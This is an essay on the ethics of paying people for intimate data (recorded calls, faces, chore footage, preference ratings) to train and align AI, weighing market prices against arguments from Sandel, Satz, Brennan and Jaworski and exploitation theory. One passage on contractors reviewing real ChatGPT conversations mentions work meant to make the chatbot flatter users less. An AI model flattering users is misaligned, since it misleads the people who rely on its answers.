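# The ethics of paying people for intimate data used to train and align AI

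## What is bought, from whom and for how much

Intimate data is data about a person's body, feelings, private relationships or values that they would normally share only with people they choose. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now pay for it. The people paid include those who record their phone calls, let a company film their faces, or judge which of two AI answers is better. Here, a seller is anyone who supplies their own data for pay, even if the contract is legally a licence rather than a sale.

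The ethical debate about these payments borrows heavily from older arguments about selling blood plasma and commercial surrogacy. Critics hold that buyers take advantage of poor sellers, that the money clouds sellers' judgement, or that nobody can properly agree to uses they cannot foresee. Others worry less about the seller than about how putting a price on private life changes it, or about the friend on the other end of a recorded call. Defenders answer that adults may do as they like with their own data, and that companies already take much of it without paying. Much of this debate depends on facts about the trade.

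### Three kinds of intimate data

Biometric data is body measurements that can identify a person, such as an iris scan, a face or a voice. Meta paid people in Pittsburgh $50 an hour for such data, according to UploadVR's *Meta 'Project Warhol' Pays Participants $50/Hour To Train Codec Avatars*. Participants mimicked facial expressions, read sentences aloud, made hand gestures and followed targets with their eyes, and the recordings were used to train Meta's model for lifelike digital doubles. Appen, a company that supplies data for AI, recruited the participants. Appen's own platform, CrowdGen, advertised similar sessions in California at the same rate. *Earn $200 by training AI avatars onsite in Fremont, CA* offered four to six hours of work, and $50 for a backup participant who turned up but got no session.

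The best-known payments for biometric data come from World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans irises so that people can prove online that they are human, rather than to train AI. In 2023 it gave most people it scanned cryptocurrency worth about $50, according to The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system*. One person in the queue in Kenya told the BBC, "I'm not worried about the data. As long as the money comes." World insists that it does not pay for scans. Biometric Update's *World rebukes coverage of Brazil’s ban on offering crypto for biometrics* treats that denial as a matter of wording, which seems right, since people who signed up with a scan received tokens.

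Emotional data consists of recordings or measurements that show what a person feels, such as a private call, a facial expression or a heart rate. Neon, an American app, pays users to record their phone calls and sells the recordings to AI companies. Handshake, which began as a job site for students and now finds people to train AI, has bought something similar from actors. In its *Improv Actor* listing, Handshake asked performers to improvise scenes with one another over video and to "recognize, express, and shift between emotions" convincingly, and put the pay at $74 an hour. Unlike a Neon caller, who is not playing a part, an actor who plays grief sells a skill and perhaps very little about any grief of their own.

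Preference data records which of several AI answers people judge to be better. Developers use it to shape how a model behaves. Lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates now do much of this grading. Whether the data is intimate depends on the question being graded. A tax lawyer who marks down a wrong answer about tax reveals almost nothing personal, but someone who decides how frank an AI should be with a user whose marriage is failing draws on values they might not discuss with a stranger.

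### How the data changes a model

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train one on recorded calls, a developer gives it a stretch of speech, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can reproduce the way people hesitate, interrupt and change tone when they are upset. If someone has also labelled a clip as angry, the developer can adjust the model until it applies that label to similar clips or produces speech that fits it.

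Preference data comes in later, when the model can already talk. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks one. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

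Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. The developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a large part of what developers mean by aligning a model. They mean getting it to behave as people want, starting with the people who compared the answers. Some newer methods drop the reward model and adjust the main model directly on those people's choices.

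### From the app to the developer

A data marketplace is a firm that buys data from individuals and sells or licenses it to AI developers. Suppose a developer wants a thousand hours of casual talk in Spanish. The marketplace posts a priced task in a phone app, sellers record and upload their speech, and the firm checks the files, removes names where it can and sends the recordings to the developer. Sellers seldom learn who the developer is. AlgorithmWatch's *A dollar for your face* (2023) reports that clients of Clickworker, a German platform, generally did not want workers to know who they were, and that Clickworker itself often did not know what product the pictures would be used for. Verb, which opened in August 2026, instead lets consumers choose which data to offer and set their own price, according to International Business Times' *A New Startup Wants To Pay People For Their Personal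 Data* (2026).

The best-known prices come from the Guardian's March 2026 investigation into the trade. Jacobus Louw, in Cape Town, earned $14 from a marketplace called Kled for a video he filmed of a walk. Another marketplace, Luel, paid $0.15 a minute. Neon paid $0.50 a minute for private calls. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech, lets people offer a clone of their voice and earn money when other customers use it.

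Ramelio Hill, in Chicago, made about $200 from Neon for 11 hours of calls, or roughly $18 an hour (30 cents a minute). At the advertised rate of $0.50 a minute, the same calls would have brought in $330. When Neon launched in 2025, it paid between 15 and 30 cents a minute, up to $30 a day, according to heise's *For AI training*. Hill's earnings match the top of that older range. Hill may have sold the calls before the rate went up, or the advertised rate may not apply to every call.

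An hourly rate is also a slightly odd measure for this sort of sale. If Hill would have rung the same people anyway, the 11 hours of calls took no extra time, and the $200 was payment for giving strangers access to the conversations. Neon markets itself on that basis, and promised users hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) paraphrases the app's pitch as "companies already know everything about you, so you might as well take the money". Eight days after launch, Neon was the second most popular free app in Apple's store, and Aiello (2026), in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?*, found it still buying calls the following spring.

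Robotics companies also buy film of housework, because robots need footage of how hands grip and move things and the internet has little of it from the right angle. Instawork, a staffing app, supplies cameras for the head, chest and wrists and pays people roughly $13 to $25 an hour, occasionally up to $50, to film themselves washing dishes or folding laundry. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) mentions one man who got $80 for two hours, and warns that workers aren't paid for footage that doesn't follow the instructions. DoorDash offers its couriers similar jobs, along with unscripted conversations in Spanish, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash's New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026). Besides the chore itself, such film shows the inside of a home and anyone who walks through it.

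*In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that contributors to Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, recorded more than a million hours of first-person video in the first month of its trial platform, and that the company counts three of the top five AI labs among its customers. At $13 an hour, Instawork's lowest rate, a million hours would cost $13 million. Memories.ai has raised $16 million in total, so unless customers paid for most of that month up front, its contributors probably earned well under $13 an hour.

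Advertised pay for judging and correcting AI answers is higher. In early December 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, put the median advertised rate for all AI training work at $50 an hour, with $35 to $150 typical. These figures cover coding and robot footage as well as preference work. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median advertised rate of $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. Workers may earn less than advertised. *Actors to train AI in emotions*, from heise, notes accusations that Handshake has withheld payments, and complaints of irregular work and falling pay at its competitor Mercor.

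The sellers at this end of the market include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Sellers at the other end are often much poorer. In 2023, Clickworker paid 3 to 5 euros for a set of selfies and offered a woman in the Philippines $1 for two pictures of her identity papers. People in Germany and the United States had mostly refused such tasks. The sociologist Paola Tubaro told AlgorithmWatch about a Venezuelan who accepted $5 for half an hour of taking selfies, when the monthly minimum wage there was $3 to $5. He said he would not have done it in better times.

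Appen pays $50 an hour for avatar sessions in the United States, while its minimum rate in Kenya is $2.00 an hour, which it notes is well above the statutory minimum of $0.73. The work differs, and the American sessions require travel to a studio, so the 25-fold gap overstates the difference in pay for the same work. But Appen may not always meet its Kenyan minimum. In 7 News' *Australia* (2025), a report on data workers in Nairobi, people said Appen had asked for photographs of children at a few cents each, and the company could not explain how it guarantees an hourly rate for work that it pays by the task.

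The newest figures on the size of the whole business come from the intermediaries. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January and no more than $10 million a year earlier. Gross revenue normally includes what such a firm pays its contractors, and most of this work is expert grading. The trade in data on people's calls, faces and kitchens is surely smaller, though nobody seems to have measured it separately.

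### Data that developers get without paying

Most people whose data trains AI receive no money for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, examined 24 major data deals and found that only 7 paid the people who created the material. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for $60 million a year, and the users get none of it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also describe a less visible exchange, in which a company offers a free or cheap service whose terms give the company rights over whatever people type.

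In September 2026 two reports showed what this can involve. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked documents to describe hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. The contractors summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique possible replies, partly to make ChatGPT flatter users less. They do not see usernames, but a summary above the conversation sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal details from the text, but concedes that it makes mistakes.

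Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had told users that people might read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after publication. Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also has people review chats from users who have switched on the relevant setting. Constantin adds that under a 2025 ruling by the European Union's top court, a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual reader could identify them. On that reading, hiding usernames from contractors does not remove a company's duty to inform its users.

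In Project Lily, contractors earn a wage for producing preference data from what users confide to a chatbot. The users are not paid, though they get to use the chatbot. The judgements of a few hundred people help to shape answers for more than 900 million.

Defenders of data marketplaces rely on this comparison, and it is fair when a company will use someone's chats regardless, since paying that person leaves them better off. But some data would not exist without the payment. Hill's calls would probably not have been recorded without Neon's offer, and companies buy footage from cameras strapped to people's wrists because they cannot collect it from the internet. These deals should be compared with no recording at all, rather than with unpaid use. Payment in these cases creates new intimate data and does not stop unpaid collection elsewhere.

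### How data differs from most goods

Someone who sells data, unlike someone who sells a bicycle, still has it afterwards, and more than one buyer can use it at a time. Economists call such goods nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2020) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that many firms can use one person's medical records or location history simultaneously. Hill still has his voice and his friendships after the sale, and can sell another call tomorrow, but he has lost control over who else can listen.

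*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes data as expensive to produce once and free to reproduce. A developer cannot judge a recording's quality without hearing it, but once it has the file it has a perfect copy, so Oderinwale and Kazlauskas expect intermediaries to remain essential. A sold file can also be passed on to others. Appen says it deletes pictures after delivering them because the copyright then belongs to the client, which leaves the person pictured dependent on a client whose name Appen will not disclose. What licences allow, and what happens when a seller changes their mind, therefore matter more for data than for physical goods.

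Different kinds of data also lose value at different rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an estimate that text for training language models loses half its value in about seven years. A face or an iris can identify a person for far longer, so the seller may still be at risk after the buyer has stopped needing the data. The same work notes that data about one person can be used to infer things about other people who haven't sold any data.

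The value of a recording depends on what else the buyer holds. One more call adds very little to a collection of a hundred thousand, so a single seller has almost no bargaining power. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that individual creators usually fall below the minimum deal size AI labs will consider. This helps explain why the marketplaces exist and why most of them set the price themselves.

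None of this makes payment a bad idea, and one well-known economic argument supports it. Many firms can use the same data at once, so society gains when it circulates widely, but a firm that owns data may hoard it for fear of helping a competitor. In Jones and Tonetti's model, giving consumers the property rights comes close to the best outcome, because they sell their data broadly and hold back where privacy matters more to them than the money. That result depends on consumers being able to judge how a loss of privacy will harm them, and the Venezuelan with his selfies had other concerns.

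## What it means to say that something should not be for sale

People who object to an app like Neon may be making different claims. Some think it is wrong to sell a recording of a private conversation at all. Others want the law to forbid it, and many would be satisfied if the app paid more or asked the other person's permission first. An argument for one of these claims often gives little support to the others.

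A sale can be wrong even if banning it would do no good, just as lying to a friend is wrong but hardly anyone wants to make it a crime. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, points out that almost every country forbids the sale of kidneys, yet a black market thrives. There can also be good reason to prohibit a choice that isn't wrong. In Satz's example, a healthy person who goes without health insurance does nothing wrong, but if enough healthy people do so, premiums rise for the sicker people who remain, more of them drop out, and premiums rise again. Sales of private data might work the same way if each sale was harmless but together they exposed people who had sold nothing.

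People who complain about how a market works, such as its prices or what sellers are told, usually want it fixed. For example, the Americans who campaigned in the 1990s for rules on credit scores, which estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, were not trying to end the trade in them.

### Fairness and corruption

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, divides objections to markets into two groups. Fairness objections concern the pressure on the seller, because someone who sells out of poverty has not agreed as freely as it seems. Corruption objections concern the good itself. Sandel holds that buying and selling can degrade a good by leading people to value it in a lower way than it deserves.

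One way to separate the fairness and corruption objections is to imagine a society in which everyone has enough money and understands the contract. Nobody there sells private calls out of need, so the fairness objection disappears. The corruption objection remains. Summarising Sandel, *Data and privacy* (Khera, 2026) notes that it applies even without inequality. If taking 30 cents a minute for a conversation with one's mother degrades the conversation, it does so even when the seller is rich.

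Sandel (2013), in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, argues that putting a price on every activity erodes moral and civic goods, so the public has to debate where markets belong. Debra Satz, a philosopher at Stanford, agrees that markets shape culture and relationships. In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, a reply to Sandel in Boston Review, Satz accepts that sale destroys a few goods, such as friendship, but argues that beyond these cases the worry that markets corrupt goods gives little guidance on where to use markets.

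Friendship is an easy case of something that should not be for sale, because a paid friend is not really a friend. A recorded call is a harder case, because someone who sells a recording of a call with a friend may still be that person's friend. People disagree about how to value a phone call, and someone who finds it vulgar to sell one has no obvious way to convince someone who doesn't.

### Satz's four marks and a recorded call

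In *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), Satz's own theory is that the worst markets damage people's ability to deal with one another as equals, without having to beg or push others around. Satz calls such markets noxious and gives four signs for recognising them.

Vulnerability means that one side is desperate or needs the deal far more than the other does. Agency is weak when people lack important knowledge about what they are agreeing to, or when the deal affects someone who takes no part in it. A market does extreme harm to an individual when it leaves them below a basic minimum of welfare or of control over their own life, and Satz takes destitution as the natural starting point. It does extreme harm to society when it damages the conditions for living as equals, for instance by making people servile or undermining democratic government.

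A high score on one mark can be enough to make a market noxious. The trade in blood diamonds is noxious because it funds civil wars and the people caught up in those wars have no say in it, which has little to do with what diamonds mean to anyone. Satz gives no formula for adding up the marks, so it takes judgement to apply them to a case such as Ramelio Hill's sale of a private call for AI training through Neon.

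Agency is weak here. The seller seldom knows which developer will get the recording, and can't tell how much it might reveal once someone combines it with other data. Satz thinks ignorance is most dangerous when a long time passes between a deal and its results, and a voice can identify a person for decades. The friend on the other end may know nothing about the deal. Even if the app keeps only the seller's half of the conversation, the file still includes whatever the seller says about the friend. This weakens the defence that everyone agreed, but it doesn't justify a ban by itself, because Satz also lists used cars among the markets in which people lack relevant information, and few people want to ban used-car sales.

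Some sellers are more vulnerable than others. For Satz, one sign of vulnerability is that someone accepts an offer that nobody with a decent alternative would. Neon was popular with iPhone owners, who are seldom destitute, so many people with alternatives were at least curious. The Venezuelan who sold selfies only because times were bad comes much closer to Satz's description. Whether people who sell recorded calls are vulnerable in this sense depends on who sells regularly and whether they stop once they find better work.

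Selling a recorded call could do the seller extreme harm, but one call among a hundred thousand will most likely change nothing in the seller's life. The dangers are that the recording leaks, or that a criminal clones the voice to defraud the seller's family. Khera describes a labourer in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, whom the state owed nearly 20,000 rupees for public works. A swindler learned of the payment through a leak and took the whole sum once the labourer had been paid. So even dull information can ruin a poor person. But the labourer had not sold anything, so his case doesn't show how risky a sale is. To judge that, we would need to know how often sold recordings leak or are traced to the people in them, and what happens to those people afterwards.

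Extreme harm to society is the hardest mark to judge. Training a speech model on a few thousand hours of casual talk does not in itself threaten democracy. The case would be different if buyers also used the calls to profile the callers, or if paid recording became so common that people grew guarded on the phone with everyone. The buyers' contracts would settle the question about profiling. Judging whether people have grown guarded would require evidence that those who know about such apps have, or have not, changed how they talk.

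Of the four marks, only weak agency is clearly present in every such sale. Satz would not support a ban on that basis alone. According to a Carnegie Council review of the book, she does not conclude that the law should ban even prostitution or child labour outright, and she looks for ways to strengthen the position of the women and children involved. For recorded calls, the equivalent would be to tell the seller who the buyer is and to ask the friend for consent.

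### Verdicts on markets in personal data

Writers who have applied Sandel and Satz to personal data have mostly been harsher, though for different reasons. The closest to Sandel is Ishmaev (2019), *The Ethical Limits of Blockchain-Enabled Markets for Private IoT Data*, which examines proposals to let owners of internet-connected household devices sell the data those devices record, with a shared digital ledger handling the deals. Ishmaev argues that even a perfectly transparent market that compensated everyone for lost privacy could get the value of privacy wrong. A data market blurs the difference between a fee, which is the price of something permitted, and a fine, which marks a wrong. Some connected toys collect sensitive data about children, and Ishmaev writes that offering money for this misses the point in the same way as offering fair wages for child labour.

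The comparison is persuasive about children, who are in no position to agree to either arrangement. It gives much less reason to object when an adult sells a call. To object to that, Ishmaev must also claim that no fee can make up for a loss of privacy, even for an adult. He suggests this when he describes personal information as part of a person and not as a possession.

In *Should personal data be a tradable good?* (2015), Beate Rössler accepts a middle position that Ishmaev reports as "incomplete commodification", on which people may trade personal data within limits and ethics must determine where trade becomes harmful. One limit concerns data that was supposed to stay within social relations. Rössler writes that trading such data "ultimately hinders and distorts my autonomy and identity" (quoted in Mainz, 2021, *Are Markets in Personal Information Morally Impermissible?*). Rössler also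 worries that advertisers use data to treat people unequally. By the test of social relations, selling a recording of a call to a friend is much more doubtful than selling a recording of sentences read from a script in a studio, even if both contain the same voice.

Abdulrahim and Famoroti (2020), writing from Lagos and building on Satz, argue in *A Noxious Market for Personal Data* that poor people will accept the lowest prices for their data, so a data market will in practice be a market in poor people's data. They compare this to vote-buying in Ekiti, one of the poorest states in south-western Nigeria, where the practice was more common in less developed communities far from the state capital and vote prices varied from place to place. The trade in selfies fits their prediction, since poorer sellers took tasks that most people in richer countries had refused.

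Abdulrahim and Famoroti conclude that privacy rights should never be for sale. Yet they suggest strict consent procedures for sensitive data and permanent rights for people whose data stays useful for a long time, and both measures would regulate a market in data rather than end it. They also leave aside the argument that privacy, like voting, is a right nobody should be able to give up, partly because they are unsure that the two rights have the same status.

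Khera, an economist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, has no such doubt and argues that privacy, like education and health care, is something citizens of a democracy need as equals. Khera finds all four of Satz's marks in the trade in personal data. For example, a student can earn a 100-rupee coupon by referring a friend to an app, which then has the friend's name and number without the friend's consent. Khera also expects little from regulation. When France fined Google $57 million for breaking privacy rules, the fine was less than 0.1% of the company's annual turnover.

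Several of Khera's examples, however, involve no payment to the people whose data was used. Flo, a period-tracking app, misled its users about privacy and passed information about their cycles to Facebook and Google. Indian welfare claimants had to consent to data sharing or give up their benefits. These cases are strong reasons to object to deceit and pressure, but a ban on paying people for data would not have prevented either case.

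Public opinion is also divided. *Blurring the moral limits of data markets* (2023) reports a representative survey of British adults, whose attitudes to being paid for biometric and emotional data varied with their background, the type of data and the kind of organisation buying it. A survey can't show what is right, but people who would sell a heart-rate record to one organisation and not to another are not objecting to the sale itself.

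A Dutch student, Shawn Buckles, auctioned his e-mails, health records, calendars and location data, and a technology news site won with a bid of $480. Evgeny Morozov's New Republic article *Selling Your Bulk Online Data Really Means Selling Your Autonomy* compares such a sale to selling oneself into slavery, because companies can use the data to steer the seller's later choices. Morozov objects far less to people donating their health records to science. But the two cases differ mostly in what the recipient does with the data, since an advertiser who got Buckles's e-mails as a gift could steer him just as well.

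### "If you may do it for free"

In *If You May Do It for Free*, a chapter of *Markets without Limits*, Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski turn that thought into the general principle that people may do for pay whatever they may do without pay. They allow exceptions for special circumstances, such as a promise not to sell. They agree that nobody should trade in sexual images of children, but only because nobody should have such images at all. Similarly, a shop should not sell a baseball bat to a man who has announced that he will kill his girlfriend with it, but giving him one would be just as wrong. To refute the principle, a critic has to find something that people may give away but not sell, and show that the payment helps explain why selling it is wrong.

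Votes are probably the best candidate for something people may give away but not sell. People may vote for a party because a friend asked them to, and Brennan and Jaworski conclude that they may also do it for $100. Satz answers that a vote is not wholly the voter's to sell, because elections are how citizens decide things together, with one vote each. On her view, a sale would be wrong even between well-informed people of equal power. Brennan and Jaworski could reply that voting badly is wrong whether or not anyone pays. But a rich buyer can get ten thousand votes from strangers without persuading any of them, which even a celebrity could not do for free. So payment does seem to be part of the wrong, and since this problem comes with every large vote market, it is hard to dismiss as a special circumstance.

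The principle fits kidneys better. Most people admire someone who gives a kidney to a stranger, and a patient benefits as much from a sold kidney as from a donated one. The usual worry, that only desperate people would sell, is about the sellers' circumstances, and a scheme that paid well and turned away anyone in desperate need could largely address it. Some critics would still object that any sale treats the body as a mere commodity. Brennan and Jaworski deny this, so the dispute is again about corruption.

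Suppose a woman gives her diary to a historian. If the diary is only about her, it is hard to see how accepting $200 for it could make a generous act wrong. If it contains a secret that her sister told her in confidence, she shouldn't hand it over, paid or not. The payment still matters, because a historian who advertises $200 a diary will collect many more such secrets than one who waits for gifts. Brennan and Jaworski accept that a market can make an existing wrong more common. Similarly, an app that pays by the minute for recorded calls gives people a reason to pass on their friends' confidences every day, which would be wrong even without payment.

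The historian could also treat the woman badly even if her diary is an acceptable thing to sell. He could offer $5 because he knows she has no food in the house, or hide his plan to sell copies to an insurer. Brennan and Jaworski's principle concerns what kinds of things people may sell, and it does not make every sale of those things acceptable. Someone can accept the principle and still think every current data marketplace treats its sellers unfairly.

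Brennan and Jaworski think that changing a market's price, form of payment or rules on who may take part should remove any given objection to its conditions. Mainz relies on this idea to answer the charge that data buyers exploit the poor. He also reports an objection from Stout and Carothers, who argue that fixing one feature of a market can spoil another. In a data marketplace, for example, a higher price gives the seller a better deal but may tempt more people to ignore the risks. A rule against buying from very poor people would stop companies from taking advantage of them, but it would also cut off this income for those who need it most.

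Mainz replies that Stout and Carothers have not found a market in which every combination of adjustments fails. He may be right, but someone who sells a call today does so on the app's current terms, and those terms are not fair merely because better ones are possible.

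## Exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. A data marketplace could do this even to a person who understood the contract, agreed to it and benefited from it. Exploitation is hard to identify in such cases because it isn't obvious how sellers are wronged if they gain and nobody forced them to sell.

Harm and coercion are easier to recognise than exploitation. Harm leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, and coercion gets their agreement with a threat. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, counts a threat as coercive only if carrying it out would be wrong. An employer who says "take this wage or I'll hire someone else" is usually not coercing anyone, because employers may normally choose whom to hire. A marketplace that offers $20 for an hour of phone calls threatens no one, and a person who refuses is no worse off than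 before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) shows how someone can gain from a deal that exploits them. A hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is far better off than without the seller, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price. This kind of exploitation leaves the victim worse off only by comparison with a fair deal, so identifying it requires knowing what a fair deal would be.

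### The fair price of an hour

Suppose 100,000 hours of recorded conversation would be worth $20 million to a developer. Plenty of people would record an hour for $10, which covers their time and their unease about strangers listening. The developer pays each of them $20, so each seller is $10 better off and together they gain $1 million. The developer gains $18 million, because it pays $2 million for recordings worth $20 million to it. The sellers get about 5% of the total gain of $19 million.

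The developer can reply to anyone who finds this outrageous that it could replace any one seller for $20, so no single hour is worth more than $20 to it. The seller would accept as little as $10, so the gain on that hour is only $10, and the seller gets all of it.

Both calculations are correct. If one person refuses to sell, the developer loses nothing because it can spend the same $20 on somebody else, but if everyone refuses, it loses its whole $18 million. Which price looks fair depends on whether one imagines a single person refusing or everyone.

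| Price per hour | Sellers' total gain | Developer's gain | What the price represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | $19 million | The least that sellers would accept |
| $15 | $0.5 million | $18.5 million | An equal split of the gain on one replaceable hour |
| $20 | $1 million | $18 million | The developer's offer |
| $105 | $9.5 million | $9.5 million | An equal split of the gain on the whole collection |
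| $200 | $19 million | $0 | The price at which the developer breaks even |

The mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining gives the same two equal splits if a dollar matters equally to both sides. Nash's solution is the price p that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. For one seller, the product is (p − 10)(20 − p), which is highest at $15. For all the sellers bargaining as a group, with nobody to replace them, it is (p − 10)(200 − p) for each hour, which is highest at $105. A price of $20 is therefore above Nash's solution for a lone seller but far below it for the group. However, the formula takes each side's bargaining position as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a traveller who has to sell a phone today because of a burglary will accept less for it, and that this doesn't make the lower price fair.

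An older definition from economics favours the developer. Joan Robinson wrote in 1933 that an employer exploits workers by paying them less than their marginal product, which is the value one more worker adds. If one more worker adds $20 an hour, a wage of $20 an hour is not exploitative. But by this reasoning, if a crowd pushes a bus out of a ditch and could have managed with any one person missing, nobody has contributed anything. Marginal product indicates how much bargaining power a worker has, but it is a poor measure of what the workers have contributed together.

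### Three accounts of the wrong

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer thought that an exploiter takes too much of the gain from a deal, but he did not think that a fair deal splits the gain equally. Suppose a hiker dying of thirst in the desert values staying alive at $1 million and buys a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker gets 99.9% of the gain, so an equal-split rule would absurdly count the hiker as the exploiter. Wertheimer thought the fair price was the one a competitive market would produce if neither side was badly informed or under undue pressure. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661, when he wrote that nobody should charge a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100.

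The $20 offer is not clearly exploitative by Wertheimer's test. There are more willing sellers than the developer needs, so competition among them could bring the price down towards $10. But the price could also rise if other developers bid for the same recordings, and since a recording can go to several buyers, a seller might collect $20 from each. Some sellers would also ask for far more than $10 if they knew how much an hour of talk can reveal. On Wertheimer's account, the sellers' ignorance matters more than their 5% share.

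The philosopher Ruth Sample sees exploitation as a failure of respect. In her view, someone whose basic needs are unmet has a claim on our help, and an exploiter treats that need as an opportunity for profit. So offering $20 may be acceptable when the seller is a comfortable student in Chicago and exploitative when the seller needs the money for food. Sample's account explains what is troubling about the Venezuelan who sold his selfies only because times were bad, but it is less useful for setting a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a customer who buys one apple from a needy seller. It is unclear how much the customer must pay, and whether the seller has to be able to live on it for a day or for a year. The same problem arises when someone sells a few hours of talk to each of several developers. Sample's account also doesn't cover unfair deals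 between rich people, such as the sale of a yacht for much less than it is worth.

On structural accounts, whether a deal is exploitative depends on the background rules that set its terms. Hillel Steiner holds that a buyer exploits a seller when an earlier injustice makes the deal better for the buyer and worse for the seller than it would otherwise have been. It therefore matters why these people would accept $10. Even at the going rate, the developer exploits them if they accept because a corrupt government has ruined their other chances of earning money, but not if they simply don't mind being recorded.

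The economist John Roemer asks what would happen if a whole group left the economy and took some assets with it. Sellers who left with only their recordings would lose their $1 million, because the recordings are of little use to them without a buyer. But if they left with an equal share of everyone's property, including the developers' computers, they might do better and the computers' owners worse. Roemer calls this capitalist exploitation if the owners also dominate the sellers. The complaint is real, but the people who clean the developers' offices could make it too, so it is a weak argument against data markets in particular.

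### Mainz's argument and the income limits

Mainz put the common worry about poor data sellers into the form of an argument, so that he could attack it:

1. Companies may trade in personal information for profit only if this does not exploit poor people and thereby lead to troubling inequality.
2. The trade does exploit poor people in this way.
3. Therefore the trade is wrong.

Mainz grants the second premise for the sake of argument, since only evidence could settle it, and disputes the first. Some of his reasons come from debates about kidney sales and sweatshops. If poor people have too few options, taking one away does not help them, and a ban leaves more room for exploitation because the trade continues illegally. Sweatshop owners at least offer desperate people something, which most of us do not. He admits that these comparisons are not decisive and that readers who object to sweatshops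 may end up objecting to data markets too.

His most important reason is that a data market doesn't have to exploit anyone. A law could set a minimum income for sellers, so that nobody sells because they are poor, or a maximum income for buyers, or both. He uses these limits to show that the fault would lie with the exploitation, not with paying for data. He doesn't recommend adopting them.

The possibility of a data market that exploits nobody is a good answer to anyone who thinks that buying data is inherently exploitative. But it doesn't refute the first premise, which rules out only markets that exploit poor people. To refute that premise, Mainz would need an example of a market that exploits poor people and is still permissible, and his only support for this is the kidney and sweatshop comparisons.

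The income limits would also work badly. A minimum income for sellers would shut out the poorest and do nothing for the rest, who would still get 5% of the gain. To enforce it, marketplaces would have to collect payslips or tax records, which many people would be more reluctant to hand over than a recording. A single worldwide minimum high enough to exclude poor people in Chicago would exclude most people in Nairobi, while a separate minimum for each country could let in people who are poor by any other standard. A maximum for buyers makes even less sense, since the buyers are companies and the richest are the ones that value a large collection at $20 million. They would have to stop buying or use a smaller firm as a front.

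Stout and Carothers (2016), in *Review of Jason Brennan and Peter M. Jaworski's Markets without limits*, object that a market's features affect one another, and use kidneys as an example. If supply and demand set the price, the kidneys go to the rich. To fix that, a government might have to replace money with something like wartime ration cards. Stout and Carothers claim that defenders of such markets, including Brennan and Jaworski, have more work to do than they admit, but not that every such market must fail.

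Suppose a regulator ignores incomes and sets a minimum price of $105 an hour for data. Each extra hour usually improves a model less than the one before, so the developer would buy only the hours that add at least $105 in value, and some people who would gladly have sold at $20 an hour would sell nothing. Sellers could avoid this by forming a union and offering all 100,000 hours as a single lot for $10.5 million, so that the developer could not save money by buying fewer. But the union would have to stop the many people outside it from selling to the developer for $20 an hour.

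*Markets Within the Limit of Feasibility* (Silver, 2021) argues that we may not create a market if its acceptable version is out of reach, even if that version is possible in principle. Brennan and Jaworski compare markets to guitar amplifiers, some of which sound good only on very specific settings. Silver points out that a bad amplifier setting does little damage and is easy to correct, whereas a badly designed market can ruin lives and is hard to change once it is running. Since the trade in intimate data already exists, regulators have to ask whether they can realistically get from the present version to a better one. A union or a minimum price at least aims to increase the sellers' share of the gain, which an income limit does not address.

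### Better than no deal

Defenders of sweatshops argue that exploitation cannot be seriously wrong if it is better for the exploited person than neglect, as Barnes explains in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*. The full version, which philosophers call the non-worseness claim, is that dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than not dealing with them if you had a right not to deal with them, you both gain and consent, and nobody else is made worse off. The same argument could also be used to defend data marketplaces. Nobody blames a developer for buying no recordings in Kenya, so it is hard to see how buying some cheaply could be worse.

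The condition about other people already excludes many recorded calls and films of people's homes, but it does not exclude recordings of someone reading scripted sentences in a studio.

The usual reply is that a deal can involve a wrong that is absent when there is no deal. According to *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016), the most widely accepted view is that this wrong is the unfair distribution of the benefits. That would explain how a developer who is free to make no offer can still do wrong by offering $20. Some of the puzzle remains, because the sellers would still prefer the unfair deal to none.

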